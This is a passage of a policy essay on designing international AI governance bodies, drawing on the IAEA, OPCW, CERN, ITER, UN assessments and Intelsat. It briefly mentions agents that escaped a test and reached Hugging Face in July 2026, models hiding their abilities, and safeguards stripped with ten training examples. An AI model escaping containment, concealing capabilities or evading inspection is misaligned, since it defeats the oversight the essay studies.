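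Nearly a year later, the agency still had not been able to verify the uranium, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*. It had also lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of seals, camera footage and visits that lets inspectors trust a new count. Iran argued that normal inspections were no longer feasible. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the IAEA insisted Iran could not suspend its agreement under any circumstances. The Director General sent his June 2026 report to the Board and the Security Council at the same time, and the Board adopted another resolution six days later (IAEA, 2026), but neither step could get inspectors back into the damaged sites.

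The accounting had worked until the bombing. Verification then failed because the IAEA needs a government's consent to enter, and Iran had much less reason to consent after two other states attacked the sites under inspection. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to make the attacks possible. A register of data centres and their power supplies would also be a list of targets, so an AI inspectorate could expect similar suspicion.

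### Inspecting private chemical plants

The OPCW resembles an AI inspectorate more closely in one respect, because most of the plants it visits belong to private companies making ordinary products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and groups chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which industry uses in bulk to make plastics. The convention also covers plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons.

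Companies report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. National law obliges companies to report and to admit inspectors, and they have no agreement of their own with the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, reports on the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Governments must declare planned Schedule 1 work at least 90 days before the year begins, and planned Schedule 2 and 3 work at least 60 days before.

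The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. Of these, 130 were at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. More than 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, so the average plant could expect a visit about once in 30 years. These plants get five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Schedule 2 plants get 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days. Inspections this rare can deter a company only if it cannot predict them and would lose a lot by failing one.

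Companies accept the visits partly because of managed access, a set of inspection rules that let a site protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Staff may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to pick some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. To protect a company's recipe, inspectors checking whether a pesticide factory makes a nerve gas ingredient can set their instrument to report only matches with the listed chemicals. If the company keeps inspectors out of a room, the government must make every reasonable effort to settle their concern another way.

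Industry does not always accept such arrangements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that American drug companies, fearing the loss of trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors.

The OPCW's strongest power is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. That state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. This three-quarters threshold makes it very hard for a suspected state's allies to block an inspection. At the IAEA, by contrast, the Board needs a majority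 to act against a state.

No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one reveals what its spies know, may face a request in return, and looks foolish if the team finds nothing. The OPCW says it still keeps its staff ready. The United States also weakened the inspection power when it joined. Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. It could write the same exceptions into an AI law.

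The OPCW relied on special fact-finding teams in Syria, where the government used chemical weapons during the civil war. Members suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council, as Wasil notes. Eliminating the rest of Syria's chemical weapons programme became much easier only after the government fell. In February 2025 the new authorities invited the OPCW's Director-General to Damascus.

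### What could an AI inspector count?

The nearest equivalent of uranium is computing power. AI chips are physical objects that few companies make, and a large training run needs thousands of them in one or a few data centres. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes starting with a register that numbers chips and records every transfer, much like the one Trager and colleagues suggested. Reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, which designs the chips, TSMC, which makes them, and four big American technology companies that use them. Auditors would then randomly check factories and data centres.

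Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if it gets there and back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Most existing chips lack the secure hardware for this, and smugglers already trade in them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an American case in which one network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips within eight months.

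An AI inspectorate would need something like nuclear accounting, with operations in place of kilograms, because inspectors can't learn what chips are being used for by counting them. The inspectors would multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, subtract the operations used by the jobs the operator has declared, and ask about the rest. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs about 10²⁶ operations a month. If the accounts are 1 per cent out, about 10²⁴ operations are missing, which is enough to train a fairly capable model. As in plutonium accounting, even a small percentage error at a large site can hide something dangerous.

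*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that chips automatically sign their own records, so that an operator could not easily falsify them. Inspectors would investigate further after a missing report, a credible tip or a pattern of use that did not match the declared work. According to the paper, though, nobody has yet shown how to verify a large run's total computation without exposing the model.

Managed access could work in a data centre. Belfield suggests that inspectors examine randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment, without looking at the company's code. Suppose a site has 5,000 racks and the operator has tampered with 50. A team that examines 50 racks will probably miss all the altered ones, but a team that examines 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

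The OPCW's timetable for challenge inspections would need changing. The host country may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the site. A factory's operators would struggle to remove every trace of a nerve agent in that time, but an AI company could copy a model elsewhere and wipe the machines in much less. An AI agency would have to rely more on records that accumulate before anyone suspects a violation.

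Inspectors could also check the models themselves, by confirming that a developer has run the agreed tests and repeating some of them. Test results indicate danger more directly than a chip count does, but no score marks the point at which a model becomes a weapon, so inspectors would have no threshold equivalent to the 25 kg of uranium-235 used in nuclear inspections.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

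The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but the computation needed for a given AI capability falls quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a historical estimate that it falls by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. An inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold and visiting smaller sites, and would eventually have to monitor home computers.

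A trained model is also a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, whereas nuclear accountants can notice a theft because the stock shrinks. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and other people can alter them cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 US cents, a job too small for any chip inspector to notice.

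Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, while a weapon normally needs around 90 per cent, so an inspector can learn a good deal from a sample. The same AI chips can run a commercial model and, hours later, train a forbidden one. They also emit no radiation that could reveal a hidden stockpile.

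In other ways AI is easier to control. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies for many steps in making advanced chips. Designers could also build in a lock that slows or stops a chip unless an authority renews its licence, which is impossible with uranium. But a government could use the lock against rivals or critics, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes requiring several parties to authorise any shutdown.

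A 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, one of the more optimistic works that Hatz reviews, concludes that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. That seems right for large training runs in the next few years. The conclusion is much less convincing for models that already exist, and it becomes less convincing each year that algorithms improve.

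### Three designs for an agency

Belfield pairs an International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, as the IAEA is paired with the NPT. The agency would set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help members benefit from AI. It would grow out of the national AI safety institutes, beginning with shared tests and checks on whether companies had published what they promised. Trial inspections of data centres would come last. Under the chips agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not avoid the restriction by stockpiling them.

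Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies at first, without China. He accepts that the plan would encourage countries to smuggle chips or make their own, and that excluded countries would resent it, but replies that export controls already have these effects. The chips agreement would at least offer those countries a way to regain access. His plan needs the US government to use chips as a reward for safety, because a country that can simply buy them has little reason to accept inspections. The government has since used chips for other purposes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how it withdrew a worldwide licensing scheme in May 2025, and three months later let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

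MIRI wants to stop the most advanced work altogether. Its draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues wrote and published in November 2025, rests on the view that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the case. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already combined parts of the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar purpose. The newer text sets two thresholds:

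| Size of training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and nearly five years to reach the upper one. But after three years of the usual progress in algorithms, less than one chip could do the work of the original 16. The draft therefore also restricts research on better AI methods, a restriction its authors say they regret. They estimate that thousands or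 tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and inspectors would interview some of them.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would handle verification. MIRI's essay on wartime coalitions defends the idea that these rivals could unite. The two countries' intelligence services would help find existing chips, and each could check the other independently. Members could respond to a state that kept building with diplomacy and sanctions, then move to other means of disrupting the work. This enforcement is stronger than the IAEA's, but after what happened in Iran, a government outside the council might well refuse to tell inspectors where its data centres are.

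Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their plan and propose introducing it in stages. Delay is a particular problem because the plan controls new training but lets people keep using existing models. They say that if someone has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments must also control its use, which requires more intrusive inspection. The agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that would have remained available under a halt to training.

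*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) also calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, but one that would do little of what the IAEA is known for. It would collect evidence, support common standards for tests and incident reports, help governments build up regulators, and provide a place to share information on frontier risks, though it would not license every model. Chesterman and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, both served on the UN's AI advisory body. They published the article in July 2026, days after OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that left out the UN.

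Chesterman and Hall would let a coalition of willing states, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, start without a universal treaty, and the United States and China could not hold up the work. They see the main conflict as between governments and private companies more than between East and West. Their plan is the easiest of the three to begin, and the agency would be useful to countries that cannot test models themselves. But most of its likely founders have no authority over the leading developers, so it would learn about an American model only what the company or the US government agreed to share, which would make it closer to a well-staffed secretariat than to an inspectorate.

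### Belfield's answers to the critics

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" usually say that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers each objection.

Belfield responds to the lack of agreement partly by pointing to the national security worries that the leading states share, and he expects tests of new models to show how large the threat is. The incidents of 2026 have provided some of that evidence. But a government can believe in a danger and still refuse foreign inspectors. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. Washington and Beijing have no similar understanding about AI, and the American vote against the UN's scientific panel suggests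 that Washington would not readily accept an inspectorate. Belfield's reply justifies starting with joint tests among allies, but it does not show that the two leading states would let inspectors in.

Belfield's reply about software is better. Although a finished model is intangible, training it takes physical equipment. He cites projections that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, with tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide such a site for long. But this reply covers only the largest runs, and Belfield says his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to spread training over many places.

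Belfield says that, by most assessments, the IAEA has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and watching for violations. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. This is partly because of alliances, cost and American pressure, so the low number doesn't prove that inspection worked. The IAEA has also been much better at discovering cheating than at ending it, as in North Korea and Iran. The Security Council and the great powers are more responsible for that failure than the inspectors are, but an AI agency would depend on the same governments.

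Wasil accepts that compliance will rise and fall with politics, so he thinks an AI agreement should delay advanced AI only long enough for scientists, perhaps in a joint international laboratory, to learn how to build it safely. They might have 10, 30 or 50 years. An inspectorate that eventually loses access could still have done its job if the research is finished by then.

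## Could states run a joint AI safety laboratory?

CERN, the particle physics organisation near Geneva, is the usual template for a joint laboratory like the one Wasil imagines. It dates from 1954 and admitted Slovenia as its 25th member state in June 2025 (CERN, 2025).

### Staff and visitors at CERN

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory does pure research on high-energy particles and takes no part in military work. It must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members are supposed to exchange people and technical information, but no state has to share anything if it thinks doing so would harm its security.

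Each member state sends two delegates to the CERN Council, one from its government and one from its scientists, who share one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, or 13 votes if all 25 states take part. Appointing the Director-General needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 17, and admitting a new member needs the votes of all 25. In practice the Council aims for near-unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The Council appoints a committee of scientists, chosen for their eminence without regard to nationality, to assess the merit of proposed research. The Director-General runs the laboratory, usually for five years, and neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

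Members also choose which research programmes to join, and they normally pay for and vote on only those. The same rule could let a state support an AI laboratory's work on reliability while staying out of, say, experiments with models built to be harmful.

Most of the scientists who use CERN don't work for it. In 2017 it had about 2,500 staff and more than 12,200 visiting scientists from institutes in over 70 countries, according to CERN's *Our people*. The staff build and run the accelerators, which smash particles together. The visitors build most of the detectors that record the collisions and analyse the data. They remain attached to a home institution (CERN 2017), which usually pays them. While at the laboratory, they work under the Director-General's authority.

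CERN's two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have separate teams and detectors. Physicists trusted the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 partly because both teams found the particle. An AI laboratory could work similarly. A few hundred engineers would run the computers and keep the models secure, while visiting teams from universities and national AI institutes would bring the experiments. Two teams could then test separately whether a model was hiding its abilities.

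### Why ITER is so late

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has had much more serious problems. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. When they signed the founding agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start up in 2016. Under the schedule ITER's managers presented in 2024, research will start in 2034 and experiments with the real fusion fuel in 2039. The new schedule added about €5 billion to costs that were already around €20 billion.

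Nobody knows the exact total cost of the ITER fusion project, because the members supply roughly 90 per cent of the project as parts instead of money. Each member has its own agency, which orders the parts from that member's companies. The central organisation in France is responsible for the overall design and assembles the parts. Governments wanted this division because they hoped their own industries would learn how to build fusion reactors.

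The division slowed the project in two ways. First, different countries make pieces of the same component. The reactor's vacuum vessel, a huge steel ring, has nine sectors. Europe is making five and South Korea four. When the first sectors arrived from South Korea, their edges didn't match the design closely enough for the welding machines, and ITER had to repair them.

Second, for years the central organisation could not order a change on its own. If engineers in France changed one part, the agencies making the neighbouring parts had to renegotiate their contracts, and they argued over who should pay. Bernard Bigot, who became Director-General in 2015, obtained more authority over the agencies and a reserve fund to settle such disputes. Other delays had little to do with the division of work. Cooling pipes cracked, the French nuclear regulator held up assembly, and the pandemic closed factories.

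CERN pays for most of its accelerators from a common budget, so its Director-General controls most of the contracts. Even so, its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, also ran late, starting in 2008 instead of 2005, and went about 480 million Swiss francs over budget. CERN also decides slowly. Its Council plans to decide on the next accelerator in 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, although the physicists have already said which one they want.

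ITER has kept rivals together better than CERN has. CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. Russia is still a full member of ITER, and it kept delivering parts that the other members needed. States that wanted to keep both the United States and China in a joint laboratory might therefore choose to accept some of ITER's inefficiency.

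An AI laboratory could avoid the worst of ITER's problems because it would not need a vacuum vessel. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that AI chips and servers are modular, so a laboratory could add computing power much faster than physicists can build an accelerator. The laboratory could also buy this equipment on the open market with pooled money. The same problems would arise, however, if each government insisted on hosting its own share of the machines.

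### Three meanings of "a CERN for AI"

People who call for "a CERN for AI" may want a safety research centre, a shared computing facility or a joint project to build advanced models. These would cost very different amounts and carry different risks.

Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project, a research centre that would borrow models from their developers. Britain, the United States, leading companies and civil society groups would probably start it, and other countries would join later so that developers around the world would take notice of the results. It would not have to be an intergovernmental body like CERN.

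Chatham House examines much the same idea. It expects a centre to produce tests of model robustness, auditing tools and data for detecting bias. Scientists could work on AI safety there without joining a technology company. If several developers trusted the centre, it could compare their models, which no single company can do. But the think tank doubts that technical research could address every risk, because some appear only when people use a model for a particular purpose. It concludes that the idea is credible but might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

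A shared computing facility would mainly help universities. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that groups of universities with budgets of $10 million to $100 million have at most a hundredth of what AI research needs. That implies a facility costing $1 billion to $10 billion, so he looks to the Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope as precedents. Academics could use it to study safety, but they could equally use it to make models more powerful.

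Plans for a joint project to build advanced models differ over who would take part. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, suggests that companies and countries pool their resources in one civilian effort, though he isn't sure it is the right plan overall. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, describes a version in which one facility would do all frontier training runs. An international agency would supervise the sharing of the finished models, and only countries that accepted its rules could import large numbers of chips. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has long hoped that developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). At Davos in January 2026, he was asked whether he would support a pause if every other big company agreed to one, and he replied "I think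 so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

In Europe, a "CERN for AI" usually means a European project. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for one. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimates that a project to build trustworthy models would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. That is roughly eight times as much per year as the 1.23 billion Swiss francs that CERN's members owe it for 2026. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* reports a complaint from an association of European AI laboratories that the Commission's own initiatives borrow CERN's name without its main strengths. The association says these include long-term public funding under a treaty and independence from both industry and the Commission.

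### The Oxford blueprint

In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025). It proposes that "bridge powers", countries that are strong in AI but cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own, build frontier models together. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, is a co-author.

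Their argument starts from countries' dependence on foreign AI. If a country relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier's government can restrict or cut off the service, but if it avoids them, it may fall behind economically and militarily. Seven months later, in June 2026, the US government's order to Anthropic illustrated the first risk.

The plan leaves the choice of members to the founders and sets no total budget. The partnership would have a few core facilities, not one for each member, because researchers do better work when enough of them are in one place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion. Appointed managers would run the work under the members' oversight, with enough freedom to avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed other joint projects. Some countries could join only as research partners.

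Abecassis and colleagues project the hardware costs of staying at the frontier by extending past trends. The cost of the leading training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the cost of the leading computing cluster by a factor of 1.9.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
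| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The actual cost would be higher, because the figures for training runs leave out researchers' pay and a leading developer may carry out several large runs a year. Other forecasts are also higher. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, and Haydn Belfield estimates that the largest clusters of 2028 will cost between $10 billion and $100 billion.

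It is doubtful that the partnership could reach the frontier. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about a fourteenth as much. The European Union plans five large AI centres with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap. But American companies sell most of those chips, so the US government could stop a project intended to end dependence on the United States.

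The blueprint's evidence on talent is also weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those countries long ago and may not want to return.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral came close to the frontier on much less money, and that a partnership could bet on new methods instead of matching American spending. But coming close may not be enough, because by their own figures, models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about three to six months, or slightly more. A partnership that finished a year behind would have spent billions on a model worse than a free one. It would at least control that model, which matters for defence and public services, and its members would have trained more experts.

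The blueprint is mainly a plan for sovereignty that also treats responsible development as an aim and a way to attract researchers. According to the blueprint, the partnership would strengthen members' military capabilities, which the CERN convention would not allow. The partnership would also add another competitor at the frontier. The blueprint suggests that competition for talent could push other developers to behave more responsibly, but it could just as easily push them to move faster.

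### Borrowing models from companies

CERN owns its accelerators, but a safety laboratory would have to study models that belong to somebody else. A developer might refuse access, since a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it.

Ho and colleagues answer that the access researchers need to a model depends on the research. They can develop many tests for dangerous abilities through an ordinary online connection. Researchers in interpretability, who study how models work inside, need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But they can often use older models, which companies guard less closely.

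This answer holds for basic research, especially since some developers publish their weights for anyone to study. It doesn't help much with urgent questions about new systems. To find out why OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, a laboratory would need the company's own models and records, and an older model might not behave the same way. Chatham House notes that the leading developers have promised access to selected researchers, but questions how much such promises mean without a legal duty. A developer that disliked a finding could end a voluntary arrangement.

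That would also put the laboratory's independence at risk. Chatham House suggests that CERN's structure could protect the laboratory from corporate influence, because many states share control and each has one vote. This would keep a company from buying a seat on the council, but it would not stop the director from softening a report if three companies supplied most of the models the laboratory studied.

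### Moving researchers away from developers

Safety researchers may do their best work inside AI companies, where they can watch a model being built and raise objections before its release. If a famous international laboratory hired them away, the most dangerous projects could lose the people who watch over them.

Ho and colleagues propose that company researchers hold a second post at the laboratory or advise it part-time. CERN's experience supports this proposal, since its visiting scientists keep their jobs at home. An interpretability researcher could similarly spend six months at the laboratory and return to the same company. Ho and colleagues also expect the laboratory's reputation and computing power to attract scientists who would not otherwise work on AI safety.

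The comparison with CERN is limited because university physicists there are free to publish, while company researchers have signed confidentiality agreements and may own shares in their employers. The laboratory would need to keep visiting company researchers away from rival companies' models and stop them from judging their own employers' models. With those rules and most recruits coming from universities, the loss to developers should be small. Pay could also be a problem, since Chatham House thinks the laboratory would need incentives that can compete with private industry's.

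### What the laboratory could publish

An AI laboratory could not copy CERN's rule on publishing everything. Openness suits particle physics because findings such as the mass of the Higgs boson don't help anyone build a weapon. But an attacker may learn how to get past a model's safeguards from a paper on how they fail, and a method that makes an AI agent more reliable also makes it more useful to a criminal.

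Ho and colleagues propose that the laboratory publish findings that matter for safety and protect the rest by restricting membership, dividing up information and reviewing results internally. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends similar levels of access for RAISE, a European initiative for AI in science. Its design has a central hub for risky projects and a looser network of researchers elsewhere.

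Such controls could work in a research centre with a few hundred carefully chosen people. They would be much harder to maintain with 12,000 visitors from 70 countries, so the laboratory would have to give up either CERN's scale or the most sensitive models. A laboratory that built frontier models would be even harder to secure, because every member would expect to use the results. If twenty governments each held a copy of the weights, a thief would only need to steal the least secure copy.

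### Would it distract from a treaty?

Some people who want binding limits on AI oppose a joint laboratory. They believe the world lacks enforcement more than it lacks research. They argue that politicians would rather open a laboratory than forbid something, so a laboratory would use up the money and attention that a treaty needs.

This objection applies strongly to a project to build frontier models. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a competitive model would need far more than that. Once governments had spent billions on such a project, they would have an interest in keeping the limit out of any treaty. The Future of Life Institute would avoid this conflict by moving all frontier training into one facility, but the leading states would have to agree to stop it everywhere else, which is nearly as hard as agreeing on a ban.

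The objection is much weaker against a safety research centre, which would be far cheaper and would give governments no stake in larger training runs. Chatham House sees such a centre as a complement to treaties and national laws. The centre could do research that a treaty depends on, such as finding a way for inspectors to verify a training run without exposing the model. Researchers could start on that problem now, using models whose weights are already public.

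## Who pays, who supplies staff and computing power, and who gets the votes?

A research centre, an inspectorate and a secretariat would all need annual funding, computing power and staff who understand AI. Members could provide these through assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments fixed by a formula, or in-kind contributions, which are staff, equipment or services supplied instead of money. The choice affects who controls the organisation, because members that pay a lot usually want more votes and can do more damage if they stop paying.

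### Paying by national income

The UN divides its regular budget by capacity to pay. In the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), members agreed the formula and the resulting percentages for 2025 to 2027. It works roughly like this:

1. Take each country's gross national income, averaged over three years and over six, usually at market exchange rates.
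2. Subtract an allowance for countries with heavy foreign debts.
3. Reduce the figure for countries whose income per person is below the average for all members. The discount is 80 per cent of the gap, so a country with half the average income per person gets a 40 per cent reduction.
4. Apply the limits. No member pays less than 0.001 per cent of the budget or more than 22 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent.

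Other members make up for the discounts. The United States pays 22 per cent and is the only country at the ceiling. China pays 20.004 per cent, Japan 6.930, Germany 5.692 and Britain 3.991. India's economy is similar in size to Britain's, but India pays 1.106 per cent, a little over a quarter of Britain's rate, because its income per person is much lower. If an AI organisation with a yearly budget of $400 million used the same scale and had the same members, the United States would owe $88 million and Tuvalu $4,000.

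CERN's members also pay in proportion to national income. A member with a tenth of the group's combined income would owe about 123 million Swiss francs for 2026. Both systems give the organisation cash, which its managers can move where they need it. Neither formula depends on how much a country uses the organisation or how much work the country creates for it, so a country with many AI developers would pay the same as a country with none if their incomes were the same.

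### Paying in people or parts

In NATO operations, each state usually pays for its own units, including wages, transport and supplies. Because each government spends its own money, they can start quickly without agreeing on a formula for sharing costs. But a country that volunteers for more work also pays more, and a poor country with skilled staff may not be able to afford to send them.

The UN pays governments a standard monthly amount for each peacekeeper they lend, whatever the soldier earns at home. The money comes from a peacekeeping budget with its own rates, which the UN sets by sorting members into levels and adjusting the rates they pay towards the regular budget. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay a higher rate for peacekeeping than for the regular budget, in effect in return for their greater power over peacekeeping.

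A flat payment per person could skew which staff governments send, because pay in AI varies widely. Suppose an organisation paid governments $15,000 a month for each model evaluator. A country that paid its evaluators $6,000 would gain $9,000 on each one, while a country that paid $30,000 would lose $15,000. The first would have a reason to send as many people as it could, and the second might keep its best people at home. The organisation would need to set its own entry test to check that the evaluators were skilled.

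ITER's founders fixed each member's share of the construction in advance. The project credits a member with an agreed value for each part it supplies, and if the part costs more, that member pays the difference. This protects the others from one country's overspending but gives every member a reason to resist design changes.

### Intelsat and the private company inside it

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a treaty organisation that ran a business. Its members paid for a network of communications satellites, used it, and shared the returns. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, traces Intelsat's origins to the space race. President Kennedy wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union. His government also worried about AT&T, which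 carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States and was planning its own satellite system. That system would probably have served mainly rich countries.

In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to build a global satellite communications system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers and the general public each held half its shares, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that made Comsat the manager of the system. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and the network reached every continent by 1969. Comsat hired other companies to build the equipment, and members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies' price and quality were competitive.

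INTELSAT's permanent arrangements took effect in 1973 and consisted of two agreements. In the first, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971), governments created the organisation and set its purposes. Each government then either signed the second, the Operating Agreement, or chose a telecommunications body, "public or private", to sign it. The signatory invested the money and received the returns. National law governed relations between a chosen body and its government. Most countries chose a state telephone company. The United States was the only founder to choose a private company, according to *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A U.S. Senate report describes that company, Comsat, as a publicly traded corporation with no government ownership.

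Each signatory's investment share matched its share of the network's use. The Operating Agreement, as published by the Macao government, measured use by the charges each signatory owed over six months and required the shares to be recalculated every March. No share could fall below 0.05 per cent.

A telephone company that accounted for 5 per cent of all use put in 5 per cent of the capital for new satellites. It paid the same charges per call as everyone else, and when the charges brought in more than the running costs, it received 5 per cent of the capital repayments and returns. If its use rose to 6 per cent the next year, it had to buy another 1 per cent of the business from signatories whose shares had fallen, which would cost $3 million if the business was valued at $300 million. A company that did not want to invest more could ask to keep a smaller share, provided others agreed to take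 up the rest.

### How Intelsat voted

Under the interim agreements, the United States began with just over 60 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Nothing could pass without its votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

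The permanent agreements reduced American control. They also divided decisions among three bodies:

- **The Assembly of Parties**, where governments met every two years to discuss general policy, with one vote each.
- **The Meeting of Signatories**, where the investing bodies met every year to set general rules on matters such as charges, also with one vote each.
- **The Board of Governors**, which ran the business, with votes weighted by investment share.

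The Board had about 20 governors, plus up to five for regional groups of small investors. It tried to decide unanimously. If it failed, a proposal on a matter of substance needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, including those of at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the others.

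On a board of 25, an American governor with 40 per cent of the voting weight could stop the others from reaching a two-thirds weighted majority. But 22 of the other 24 governors could still pass the proposal regardless of their weight. The United States, as the largest investor, therefore had a great deal of influence but needed at least three allies to block a proposal.

### Why Intelsat became an ordinary company

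For years, Intelsat was the only supplier of some global satellite services. Then PanAmSat, the first private company to attempt a global satellite system, began launching satellites in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. According to the GAO report, competitors complained that Intelsat had legal immunity and often paid no tax. Intelsat's own managers thought that decisions among governments took too long. Forethought adds that Intelsat had to charge every country the same price. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, they therefore fell in poor countries too, and rich members lost interest in supporting the system. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the original American motive for supporting Intelsat.

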